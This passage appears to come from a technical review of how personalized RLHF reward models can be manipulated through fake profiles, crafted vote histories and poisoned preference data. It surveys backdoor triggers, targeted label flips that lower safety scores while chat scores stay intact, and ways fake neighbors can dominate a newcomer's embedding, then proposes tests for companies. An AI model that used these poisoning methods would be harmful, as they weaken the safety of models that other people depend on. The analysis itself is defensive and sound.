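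This second version reached 91.63% accuracy with just ten comparisons per new user, though in an easy test where every user preferred either longer or shorter summaries. Chen and colleagues also suggest placing new users who haven't made any comparisons at the average of all training users. With 50 fake profiles among 5,000 genuine users, the fakes would supply about 1% of that average, so this way of manipulating the model seems minor.

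### Histories that pass through an encoder

An encoder is a neural network that reads a user's comparisons and turns them into a vector, z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use one in place of fitting weights. Their method, VPL, computes the reward as

r(x, y, z), with z drawn from q(z | history).

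The encoder q outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, and the variance measures the uncertainty about the user. When a new user joins, both networks stay frozen and the history affects only that user's z. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey in which each person answers two to eight questions from a known list.

All training users shape the encoder, so fake profiles could change how it interprets honest histories. If many fake accounts preferred both short answers and risky ones, the model might learn to infer a preference for risky answers from a preference for short ones. An honest newcomer who likes short answers would then get the wrong z. The same false association could form in one of LoRe's basis rewards.

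Sometimes z has no effect on the reward. The reward network can predict many votes from the answers alone, so it may learn to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. A collapsed model can't be manipulated or personalized through a user's history. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for collapse by reversing every vote in a history. On a toy dataset about pets, an encoder built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave the original and reversed histories practically the same z. With a three-billion-parameter model, the mean of z changed sign, as it should for a user with opposite tastes.

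Kim and Kim's own method, SPL, trains the encoder to produce this mirror image when the votes are reversed. It also gives z more influence on the reward when the history contains a strong signal of preference than when the signal is uncertain. A liar who votes consistently would presumably have more influence than an honest person with mixed tastes.

An encoder can also produce LoRe-style weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VRF. VRF estimates the user's position from each comparison separately, then averages the estimates, counting the more certain ones more heavily. An estimate with a quarter of the variance counts four times as much. VRF then compares the average with a set of learned prototypes and converts the distances into non-negative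 weights that sum to one.

Lee and colleagues criticize earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation, because patterns from other people could make up for scarce data. This isolation is an advantage for security. VRF keeps much of it, since it uses other users' data for a newcomer only through the prototypes and other shared parts, which are already fixed when the newcomer arrives.

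Knowing which design a company uses isn't enough to predict how strongly its model responds to a history. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.75% accuracy for VPL on UF-P-2, a test with two types of simulated user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones. On a test of the same name, Wang and colleagues measured 50.16% for VPL, barely better than guessing, and 52.68% for SPL. The two groups used different language models and may have prepared the data differently.

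### Histories written into the network

Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, responds much more strongly to votes. It makes a personal copy of some of the network's parameters, called fast weights, and changes them a little for each comparison in the user's history. If W is one of these parameter matrices, each comparison adds

η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

to W. Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, v is a vector linked to high reward, and η is the step size. Later answers gain reward if their internal vectors resemble those of the chosen answers, and lose reward if they resemble those of the rejected ones.

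Wang and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single block of this kind, reversing every vote produces an equal and opposite change in the margin between any two answers. In their experiments, reversing the votes changed an average of 77.81% of previously correct predictions, compared with 14.05% when the model read the history as text.

Unlike Bradley-Terry corrections, these updates don't shrink as the model gets better at predicting the vote, so the tenth vote of a kind adds as much to the fast weights as the first. The update formula doesn't limit their total effect. If one false vote lowered a safety margin of 1.5 by 0.1, sixteen similar votes would make it negative, though the effects may not add up this neatly because the full method changes several layers.

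P-TTT was also the most accurate method that Wang and colleagues compared, scoring 75.40% on UF-P-2 against 69.55% for the runner-up, MRM. This complicates defense, because the responsiveness that helps honest users probably helps dishonest ones too. A new user's fast weights affect nobody else, but fake profiles in the training set could still influence the starting parameters for every user's copy.

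### Histories turned into text

Instead of giving the reward model the old comparisons themselves, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, have one language model condense the history into a short description, which a second one reads when it scores an answer:

r(x, y | z), where z is the summary of the user's history.

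The method, called PLUS, alternates between training a summarizer and training a model that uses the summaries to predict users' votes. Both train on all users' data. The summarizer receives a higher reward when its summary improves the other model's predictions, so it learns to include whatever helps prediction. After training, a new history changes only its owner's summary.

PLUS can work without votes. On UF-P-2, it reached 68.30% accuracy from conversations without preference labels, close to the 69.40% it reached from labeled comparisons. An outsider who can get text into a victim's conversations might therefore influence the summary without persuading the victim to vote.

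A summary can also describe a taste that none of the training users had. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on people who liked either cats or dogs and tested it on people who liked birds or rabbits. It predicted 93.67% of their choices, compared with 72.50% for a model that read the full history. LoRe can only combine the tastes in its basis rewards, so PLUS may be able to represent a wider range, though nobody seems to have tested how it scores a dangerous answer when the summary describes a user who wants one. PLUS's accuracy also varies a good deal between experiments, and Wang and colleagues measured only 51.76% on UF-P-2.

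The victim of a tampered history could read the summary and notice the mistake. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries, which would help such a victim but would also let a dishonest user write the desired description directly. A false summary could affect how answers are written as well as how they are scored. Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o to personalize its answers, and a reward model that knew the users' stated preferences favored the personalized answers over the ordinary ones 72% of the time.

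### CoPL and the newcomer's neighbors

In all these designs, freezing the shared parts prevents one newcomer's history from affecting another newcomer, and fake profiles in the training set can affect newcomers only through those shared parts. Fake profiles can affect newcomers more directly in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which builds a newcomer's vector by combining the vectors of existing users who seem to agree with the newcomer, much as the nearest-neighbor recommender predicted Alice's rating from Ben's and Cara's.

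Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users who voted on pairs of answers from a fixed set of 25,993. Each user voted on 8 randomly chosen pairs in the simpler setting and 16 in the harder one. In other versions, users voted on 8 or 16 pairs on average. The system gives every user and every answer an embedding (a vector) and links each user to the answers they chose or rejected. Over four rounds, it updates each user's embedding using those of the answers they voted on, and each answer's embedding using those of its voters. A fake profile can therefore influence the embeddings of genuine training users who voted on the same answers, and of users a few links further away.

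When a newcomer has voted, the system finds the training users who chose at least one of the same answers. It gives each of these neighbors an alignment score:

γ(v) = Σ log sigmoid(s(v, a) − s(v, b)).

The sum runs over the newcomer's votes for an answer a over an answer b, and s(v, a) is the model's prediction of how much neighbor v would like a. The score is always negative, and it is closer to zero when the neighbor's predicted preferences match the newcomer's votes. The neighbor's share of the newcomer's embedding is

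weight(v) = exp(γ(v) / κ) / Σ exp(γ / κ),

where the sum runs over all the neighbors and κ, the temperature, controls how strongly the system favors the best matches. The newcomer's embedding is the weighted sum of the neighbors' embeddings. The newcomer's votes only determine whose embeddings to copy, and a copied embedding also reflects every other vote its owner cast, including any for harmful answers.

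Suppose a newcomer has 20 genuine neighbors, each with a score of −4, and 5 fake ones, each with a score of −2, and the temperature is 1. If the newcomer cast eight votes, these scores mean the model gives each vote an average probability of about 61% for a genuine neighbor and 78% for a fake one.

| Neighbors | Number | Score | exp(score) | Total | Share of the newcomer's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
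| Genuine | 20 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 35% |
| Fake | 5 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.68 | 65% |

With these invented scores, one fifth of the neighbors supply about two thirds of the embedding. The figure does not come from a measured attack. The fake profiles could score better for the same reason that the average-attack profile resembled Alice.

Choi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07 for newcomers, which makes the weighting far more extreme. At that setting, a lead of two points multiplies a neighbor's weight by more than two trillion, so the fake profiles in the example would supply almost all of the embedding. But the low temperature can also protect the newcomer. If a single genuine neighbor scored 0.3 points higher than each of the five fakes, the fakes together would supply only about 6% of the embedding. The attacker mainly needs a fake profile that matches the newcomer better than any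 genuine neighbor does, and extra profiles that match less well add almost nothing.

The survey makes it harder for an attacker to get into a newcomer's neighborhood. With 10,000 users casting eight votes each, each pair gets about three votes. The eight pairs a newcomer votes on will have about 25 other votes, so the neighborhood in the example is about the right size. Because the system assigns pairs at random, an attacker would need roughly 2,000 fake accounts, or an attack size of 20%, to place five of them near a typical newcomer. If each fake account could vote on 80 pairs, about 200 accounts would be enough. The danger would also grow if people could choose which pairs to vote on, or if the survey were much shorter.

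Choi and colleagues tried two other ways to set a newcomer's embedding. A plain average of the neighbors would reduce the fakes' share in the example to 20%. Fitting the embedding directly to the newcomer's votes would eliminate the copying. In the four-group version of the test, accuracy was 61.62% with weighted neighbors, 59.91% with the plain average and 59.24% with direct fitting. Direct fitting was therefore about 2.4 percentage points less accurate than weighted neighbors.

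| Design | What a newcomer's history sets | Data per newcomer | How earlier fake profiles can reach the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to one | A few comparisons | Basis rewards |
| PReF | Coefficients of either sign | 10 to 20 answers to chosen questions | Shared functions |
| MRM | Weights a few steps from a common start | A few comparisons | Basis rewards and starting weights |
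| PAL | A position among prototypes | 10 to 20 comparisons | Prototypes, the shared map and the average starting point |
| VPL, SPL | A vector from an encoder | 2 to 8 comparisons for VPL | Encoder and reward network |
| VRF | Non-negative weights from an encoder | A few comparisons | Prototypes and basis rewards |
| P-TTT | A copy of some network parameters | A few comparisons | Shared network |
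| PLUS | A text summary | Comparisons or conversations | Summarizer and reward network |
| CoPL | A mixture of neighbors' embeddings | 8 or 16 comparisons | Shared network and copied embeddings |

### From star ratings to comparisons

With ordinary votes as fillers and a harmful type of answer as the target, each recommender attack has a rough counterpart in comparison data.

| Recommender attack | Nearest counterpart in comparisons | What probably changes |
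|---|---|---|
| Random | Random votes on ordinary prompts | The profile resembles hardly anyone |
| Average | Votes for the answer most people would choose | The profile resembles many people slightly |
| Bandwagon | Obvious votes on the prompts that most users see | It needs a common set of prompts |
| Segment | Votes typical of one group | It needs prompts on which groups disagree |
| Love/hate | Ordinary votes, plus votes against safe answers | It loses the advantage of extreme ratings |
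| Optimized | Votes calculated to lower a chosen group's safety margin | The chatbot may never write the required answers |

Random votes have no overall average to cluster around, unlike random ratings. If CoPL could not predict a random voter's preferences at all, it would give each of a newcomer's votes a probability of 50%. The alignment score for eight votes would then be about −5.5, worse than that of the genuine neighbors in the example.

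The average attack carries over better to personalized reward models. Choi and colleagues trained a single reward model for everybody and tested it on two groups of users. It predicted 74.52% of votes on pairs where the groups agreed, but only 49.86% where they disagreed. An attacker could presumably use an ordinary reward model like this one to choose filler votes that would make a profile look normal without placing it in a particular group. To mount a segment attack, they would need to know how the group votes on the disputed pairs.

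Films stay in the catalogue for years, but a chatbot usually writes new text for each request. Two users may never vote on the same answer, so a system can't compare them as directly as people who have rated the same films. An attacker also can't promote one particular answer, so the attack works only if the model generalizes to new answers of the target type. CoPL's fixed survey is something like a catalogue, so the older attacks fit it more closely than they fit the other designs.

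A vote only compares two answers, so if both are equally cautious, it reveals nothing about the user's taste for caution, however many times the attacker repeats it. To lower a safety margin directly, the attacker needs pairs in which one answer is clearly riskier, and a chatbot that reliably refuses dangerous requests rarely produces them. The love/hate attack relies mainly on a wide gap between the target's rating and the profile's average, which votes can't create because no single vote can be more extreme than another.

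The last difference may help the attacker most. In a basic rating system, a five-star rating for *Alien* mainly affects *Alien* and the films linked to it through shared ratings. A language reward model represents answers by features that appear in every subject, such as tone, length and willingness to give details. Someone who keeps voting for blunt answers about cooking may therefore also raise the reward of blunt answers about medicine. The birds-and-rabbits result shows that a preference model can apply what it has learned to a new topic, at least in a simple case. A crafted history might therefore lower the safety margin on dangerous prompts even if it contains no such prompts.

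Shared features may also make fake profiles less effective during training. Fake profiles would have to outweigh all the honest votes that determine how a model treats bluntness or caution, and there may be thousands of these across many kinds of prompts, far more than the ratings of an obscure film. This protection would be weakest for features that appear in few honest comparisons, which could easily include those that distinguish a dangerous answer from a safe one.

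## What experiments with poisoned preference data have found

Several research groups have tested how many false votes it takes to outweigh honest ones, though only on models that treat all users alike. They falsify part of a preference dataset, train a model on it, and compare the result with one trained on the original data.

An attacker can create falsified, or "poisoned", comparisons by label flipping, which reverses the vote in an existing comparison, or by injection, which adds new comparisons. In early studies, Wu and colleagues flipped votes, while Baumgärtner and colleagues injected new pairs in *Best-of-Venom* (2024). Rando and Tramèr (2023) used poisoned feedback to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

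Many of the later experiments have no separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, but it defines the reward of answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the answer, and β is a constant. Experiments with DPO usually measure the model's outputs, which depend on its earlier behavior as well as on the preferences it has just learned.

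### Backdoors in 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One attack aimed to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They took 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and added a short everyday question to each prompt as the trigger. They then used GPT-4o-mini to work the target term into the chosen answer. They measured success by how many percentage points more often the model mentioned the term when the prompt contained the trigger.

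Results varied widely between models, from an average success of 0.7 points across the four names for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. They also varied by name. On the Mistral model, success was 86 points for Starbucks but only 4 for Tesla. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. The trigger mattered as much as the model. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, replacing the everyday question with an out-of-place word raised success from 6 points to 97. The claim that 3% poisoned data is enough therefore means little unless one also knows the model, the goal and the trigger.

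Another attack flipped votes to make answers worse in one respect. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by no more than 12. For comparison, answers to clean prompts in a related test scored about 63 for helpfulness. Only one of these experiments covered harmlessness, the quality closest to the safety margin. In that experiment, poisoned training lowered Llama-2-7b's harmlessness score by 23 points when the trigger was present. With four alternatives to DPO, including one designed to tolerate wrong labels, the score still fell by 16 to 22 points.

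Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. In a personalized model, the user's history is part of the input, so it could act as a trigger and determine when the model applies a false preference.

Poisoning might also affect inputs that only resemble the poisoned ones. Fu and colleagues labeled every prompt with a year and poisoned only prompts labeled 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years up to 2023 and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027 (28 and 32), which had not appeared in training. If a personalized reward model generalized across users as this model did across years, fake profiles would affect honest users who resembled them but not other users. The segment attack has this effect on recommenders, but nobody has measured it in a reward model.

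The topic of a prompt can also serve as the trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned pairs favor a negative stance toward AI whenever the prompt is about AI. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, both models tested learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, and the attack carried over to new prompts. Both models still improved on the benchmark for ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no sign of the attack.

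### Random and targeted flips

Flipping votes at random does little harm, for a simple reason. If people choose the safe answer with probability p, and an attacker flips a random share q of the votes, the share of votes for the safe answer becomes

p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q.

With a safety margin of 1.5, the share p is 0.82. Flipping 5% of the votes lowers p to 0.79, which corresponds to a margin of 1.3. The margin becomes negative only if the attacker flips more than half of the votes.

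Flips concentrated on one kind of comparison are far more damaging than flips spread across the dataset. Suppose 8% of the comparisons in a dataset set a safe answer against a dangerous one, and an attacker flips 5% of the dataset, all from this group. Five eighths of those comparisons now have false labels.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on actual reward models, so their results are more relevant here than those obtained with DPO. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. To find the most influential comparisons, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into interpretable features. They identified 32 features related to safety and flipped the comparisons in which these features most favored the chosen answer. They also tried flipping comparisons selected at random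 or by the gap between the two answers' rewards.

The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

| Votes flipped | Random flips: safety / chat | Selected by reward gap: safety / chat | Selected by safety features: safety / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.9 / 89.1 |
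| 0.5% (about 510) | 94.7 / 90.2 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 86.9 / 90.8 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 91.1 |
| 2.5% (about 2,550) | 93.9 / 89.1 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 82.2 / 90.8 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 93.9 / 84.6 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 75.1 / 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 well-chosen preference labels lowered the model's safety score by eight points and left its chat score intact. Flipping ten times as many labels at random lowered the safety score by one point. Choosing which labels to flip by reward gap lowered both scores, which would make the attack easier to notice.

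This attacker can see and relabel everyone's comparisons, and has a reward model trained on the same data. It also matters how well the attacker chooses which votes to flip. When Shi and colleagues skipped the step that adapts the autoencoder to safety data, flipping 0.5% of the votes lowered the smaller model's safety score by only one point, instead of nine. At 5%, the attack worked almost equally well with or without that step. An ordinary user can't relabel other people's votes. The nearest equivalent is to vote honestly on most questions and lie only where one answer is clearly riskier, and nobody seems to have measured how well that works.

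### The smallest set of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, treat choosing which preference labels to flip as the mathematical problem of finding the fewest flips that will produce the policy the attacker wants. A policy here is a set of probabilities for the model's answers.

Their method depends on the fact that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, flipping a vote has a fixed effect, whatever the model has learned so far. In the earlier example, a vote for answer a pushes the difference in rewards up in proportion to 0.18, and a vote for b pushes it down in proportion to 0.82, so changing one vote into the other shifts the push by exactly 1. The shift is the same for any two rewards because the two probabilities always add up to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that the effect is fixed for DPO in log-linear models, where fixed features of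 an answer determine its probability, and show that linear reward models have a similar property.

The attacker then needs a set of comparisons whose fixed effects add up to the required total. Finding the smallest such set is very hard in general, so Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. They also prove limits that help a defender. No single flip can contribute more than 2β, so an attacker who needs a total effect of size G must flip at least G / (2β) votes. An attack with a given number of flips becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, when the comparisons differ, because their effects then point in different directions.

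In a test with 50 real comparisons, both methods found the seven flips that Yang and colleagues had chosen in advance. The faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. Training on the flipped data produced a policy 0.224 away from the clean one and 0.012 away from the attacker's target. Choosing the flips in advance guaranteed that a solution existed, which a real attacker couldn't count on. The features in this test also stayed fixed, while those in a large language model change during training. However, some personalized designs fit a new user in roughly this way, with fixed features and a few dozen comparisons.

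### An attacker with only prompts and votes

Hillel and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has only a chatbot user's access. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, and they checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of paired comparisons. The standard dataset had 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

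The first experiment tested how much harm was possible if an attacker could write the training data directly. The attacker tried to make the model accept false claims about invented animals. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

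When an ordinary user's prompts had to draw the false claim out of the model, they succeeded in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen and 68% with Zephyr. Votes on such answers had these effects:

| What the votes promoted | False or insecure choice in two-choice questions | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51%, up from 5% | None with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
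| Invented animals, with the target question added to the prompt | 65%, up from 5% | See below |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | None with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

For false claims, the effect on open questions almost disappeared. Hillel and colleagues had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples to make the model produce the false content in 16% of its answers.

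The two-choice results may still matter for reward models, which compare existing answers. A reward model can learn to prefer a false answer without learning to write it, but the preference has no effect unless the language model produces that answer.

Insecure code was the exception. The poisoned votes favored programs that skip a check on a website's identity, a shortcut the model already knew. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a known behavior is easier than replacing what a model believes. Familiar kinds of bad advice may therefore be easier to promote than invented facts, but Hillel and colleagues did not test requests that the model would normally refuse.

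The training method also made a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported rates of 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones. They describe the effects as comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Personalized reward models mostly learn from pairs, as DPO does, so the lower figures may apply better to them. All these experiments used simulated feedback, and a commercial system might filter out some votes.

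### Whether the number or the share of false votes matters

If an attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned, a large company is fairly safe, since no attacker can supply 5% of its data. Its size offers no protection if success depends on the number of poisoned samples instead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) supports the second view, though its experiments used poisoned training text, not votes.

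Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about feedback. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples was the smallest number for which they report a statistically significant effect. With 10,000 ordinary examples added, making the poison about 1% of the data, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The rate was 34% before the attack because the model often guessed wrongly about financial news.

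Fu and colleagues, by contrast, express their results as shares. They varied the poison from 0.01% to 5% of the data and fitted a formula for three of their models. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla it is

log f = 143.37 × s − 7.41,

where s is the share of poisoned comparisons and f is how often the model mentions Tesla. The formula gives 0.25% of answers at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula suggests otherwise. At a share of 0.1%, f is 0.07%, barely above the 0.06% it gives for no poison at all. The fit also has limits, since the version for Llama-3-8b and Trump predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a share of 3%. And because the size of the dataset stayed the same, number and share rose together, so this experiment can't tell which of them mattered.

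Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approach the question through theory. They ask how many comparisons an attacker must inject to impose a chosen policy. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and training penalizes large weights. For single prompts and answers, one of their results says that the attacker never needs more than

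(c × L² + 2 × n × L) / 0.278

injected comparisons, rounded up. Here n is the number of existing comparisons, c is the strength of the penalty, and L is the length of the vector of weights that the attacker wants the model to learn.

The number 0.278 is the most that one comparison can contribute. A comparison contributes almost nothing if the target model would predict the vote with near certainty or if the two answers are nearly identical. It contributes the most when the answers' rewards differ by about 1.28. If c and L are both 1, the formula gives 4 comparisons when there are no existing comparisons, 148 when there are 20 and about 72,000 when there are 10,000.

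These numbers are always enough, but an attacker may need fewer. Yang and colleagues overstate this work when they say it shows that the number of injected pairs an attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum, which shrinks as the dataset grows because the existing comparisons may already favor what the attacker wants. If they favor it strongly enough, the attacker doesn't need to inject any. Nika and colleagues also find that the further the target is from the model's original behavior, the better DPO resists the attack compared with training that uses a separate reward model.

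These results are consistent with each other if the attacker only has to outweigh the honest votes on the same kind of answer. Suppose that 100 false votes favor a certain kind of harmful answer and that honest users always vote against it. With no penalty on large rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula sets the safety margin to log(honest votes / false votes). Ten honest votes on that kind of answer give a margin of −2.3, and 1,000 give +2.3. Adding 10,000 votes about recipes changes neither margin if the model treats the two subjects separately.

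Hillel and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way, since ordinary feedback did not cover their false headlines. The formula of Nika and colleagues covers the worst case for the attacker, in which all the existing data may count against the attack. For a company, the number of votes that compare a safe answer with a dangerous one is therefore more informative than the total number it collects.

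### When a reward rests on 10 to 20 votes

The part of a personalized reward model that is specific to one user may depend on 10 to 20 comparisons. One false vote in twenty is 5%, the highest share that Shi and colleagues tested, and two in twenty is 10%, the share in most of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. But these findings don't apply directly to many personalized designs, which adjust only a few numbers, because the researchers retrained a large part of a network.

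In the earlier example of the PReF design by Shenfeld and colleagues, with one shared function, ten honest votes in the same direction produce a coefficient of 1.63. Flipping two of those votes lowers it to 0.90, and flipping five lowers it to zero. Adding a false vote has less effect than flipping an honest one. Five added votes lower the coefficient to 0.54, and it takes ten to bring it to zero.

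These figures apply to an outsider who tampers with part of an honest person's history. A user who opens an account in order to lie has no honest votes to outweigh, so the share of poisoned votes is not a useful measure. The penalty on large coefficients still limits this user, as do any other limits in the design. This is Nika and colleagues' case with no existing data. With a penalty strength of 1, four ideal comparisons are enough for a weight vector of length 1, and 33 for one of length 3. An ordinary user, who can't design ideal pairs of answers, would probably need more.

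Experiments on the share of poisoned data are more relevant to fake profiles, whose data competes with honest users' data when developers train the shared parts of the model.

### The missing test on personalized reward models

No published experiment appears to have tested fake profiles or crafted histories on a personalized language reward model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) comes fairly close. It considers a company that recruits malicious users to vote on a competitor's platform so that the competitor's model drifts away from what its customers want. The attack uses a reward model learned from honest users to choose which votes to flip, and the analysis allows for some false votes never reaching the training data. But the reward depends only on the item, not on who is asking.

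People may also misreport their preferences for less hostile reasons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that people can gain by misreporting when a shared reward model combines their votes without accounting for hidden differences between them. Someone with unusual tastes might exaggerate them to shift the shared model toward those tastes. Personalization could weaken this motive, since an honest history would already get them answers they like.

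The experiments on ordinary models suggest that fake profiles could change the shared parts of a personalized model. Basis rewards are learned from votes through the same formula as ordinary rewards, and that formula doesn't distinguish false votes from sincere ones. But we can't infer the size of the change from the measured effects. An ordinary reward model has to compromise when false and honest votes conflict, so the false ones lower the safety margin for everybody. A personalized model can fit both by treating the fake profiles as a group with its own tastes. Most honest users might then notice no change, while those who resemble the fake profiles could be worse off than with an ordinary model.

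Fake profiles could also help a later attacker without affecting any honest user. If they led LoRe to devote one basis reward to harmful answers, the lowest safety margin a new user could get would drop, and a new user could put most of their weight on that basis reward by casting a few dishonest votes. An experiment could test this by training the same model with and without the fake profiles, then giving both versions the same dishonest history.

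## How to test a personalized reward model for manipulation

A company can run the missing experiment on its own model by fitting the model twice, on data that differ only in the crafted histories, and having both versions score the same safe and harmful answers. Most of the work is choosing histories and answers so that only manipulation could explain a difference in the scores.

### Choose the attacker and the budget

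The threat case determines what the tester changes and whose rewards they measure.

| Attacker | What the tester changes | Whose safety margin the tester measures | What the tester refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user lying about themselves | One newcomer's whole history | That user's | Only the user's own part |
| An outsider tampering with an account | Some of an honest user's votes | The victim's | Only the user's own part |
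| Someone running fake profiles | The training data, by adding accounts | Genuine users with untouched histories | The shared parts, then each user's part |

Refitting one user's part of the model takes little compute, so a company can try thousands of false histories against a single trained model. Testing fake profiles requires a new training run for each attack, so the tester will have to pick a few attacks carefully.

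The attacker's budget is the number of accounts and the number of comparisons in each. It should start low, because personalized models respond to very little data. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues needed only five comparisons from a new user to beat an ordinary reward model. A sensible range might be from five comparisons to several times what an honest user supplies. The tester also has to decide whether the attacker controls only the votes or the prompts as well.

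The number of fake profiles to test depends on the number of training users. *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalized reward models, simulates 100 users with 20 samples each in one of its tests. A 1% attack on that population would be a single fake profile, which is too coarse to be very useful. With about 1,200 training users, it would be 12. Testing several numbers of fake profiles and reporting the smallest that does harm is more informative than reporting a pass or a fail at one number, because nobody knows how many a real attacker would create.

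### Choose data that identify the user

Many public preference collections, including HH-RLHF, don't record who cast each vote. The best-known exception is PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, often about their values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. The tester can turn two ratings of answers to the same prompt into a comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger collection called Community Alignment.

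Other data sets simulate the users. In *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), each user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so a tester can create as many users as the experiment needs. UltraFeedback-P, which Poddar and colleagues used for their UF-P-2 test, has only a few types of user.

| Data set | Users | Comparisons per user | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
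| PRISM | 1,500 real people | Median of 19 | Honest people with unusual views | Only one person rated each prompt's answers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 real people | Median of 67 | Designs that compare users on the same prompts | Covers only five countries |
| PersonalLLM | Any number, simulated | The tester decides | Attacks on large populations | Tastes can only be mixtures of ten reward models |
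| UltraFeedback-P | A few simulated types | The tester decides | Quick first checks | Users of one type are nearly identical |

Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. This overlap matters for a design like CoPL, which looks for neighbors who chose the same answers.

Simulated users are poor substitutes for individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned to compare four chatbots, and GPT-4o played each of them in a parallel experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real people did. But when GPT-4o held its own conversations with the chatbots, it picked the individual's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the person's real conversations raised this to 40%. For comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69%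 of the time. The simulated users also avoided subjects such as abortion, resembled one another far more than real people do, and ranked the chatbot they saw first as the best in 45% of trials.

GPT-4o is an old model, and better simulators exist, but simulated users who are nearly identical could still distort a manipulation test in either direction. Attacks could look too strong because fake profiles might more easily resemble everyone at once, or too weak because the test would leave out the honest people who are hardest to tell from attackers. A reasonable compromise is to use simulated users to choose which attacks to test, and real histories to produce the results that matter.

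With any dataset, the tester should first check that the model learns from honest histories. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that several personalized designs trained on PRISM all predicted new users' choices less accurately than a reward model that ignored the user. A model that ignores votes would pass a manipulation test because crafted votes can't affect it, and that protection would disappear once someone improved the personalization.

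### Set aside safe and harmful answers

Next, the tester needs prompts that don't appear in any history and that each have one safe and one harmful answer. The personalization data sets don't contain such pairs. Zollo and colleagues deliberately chose answers that differ little in toxicity or misinformation, so that choosing between them would be only a matter of taste.

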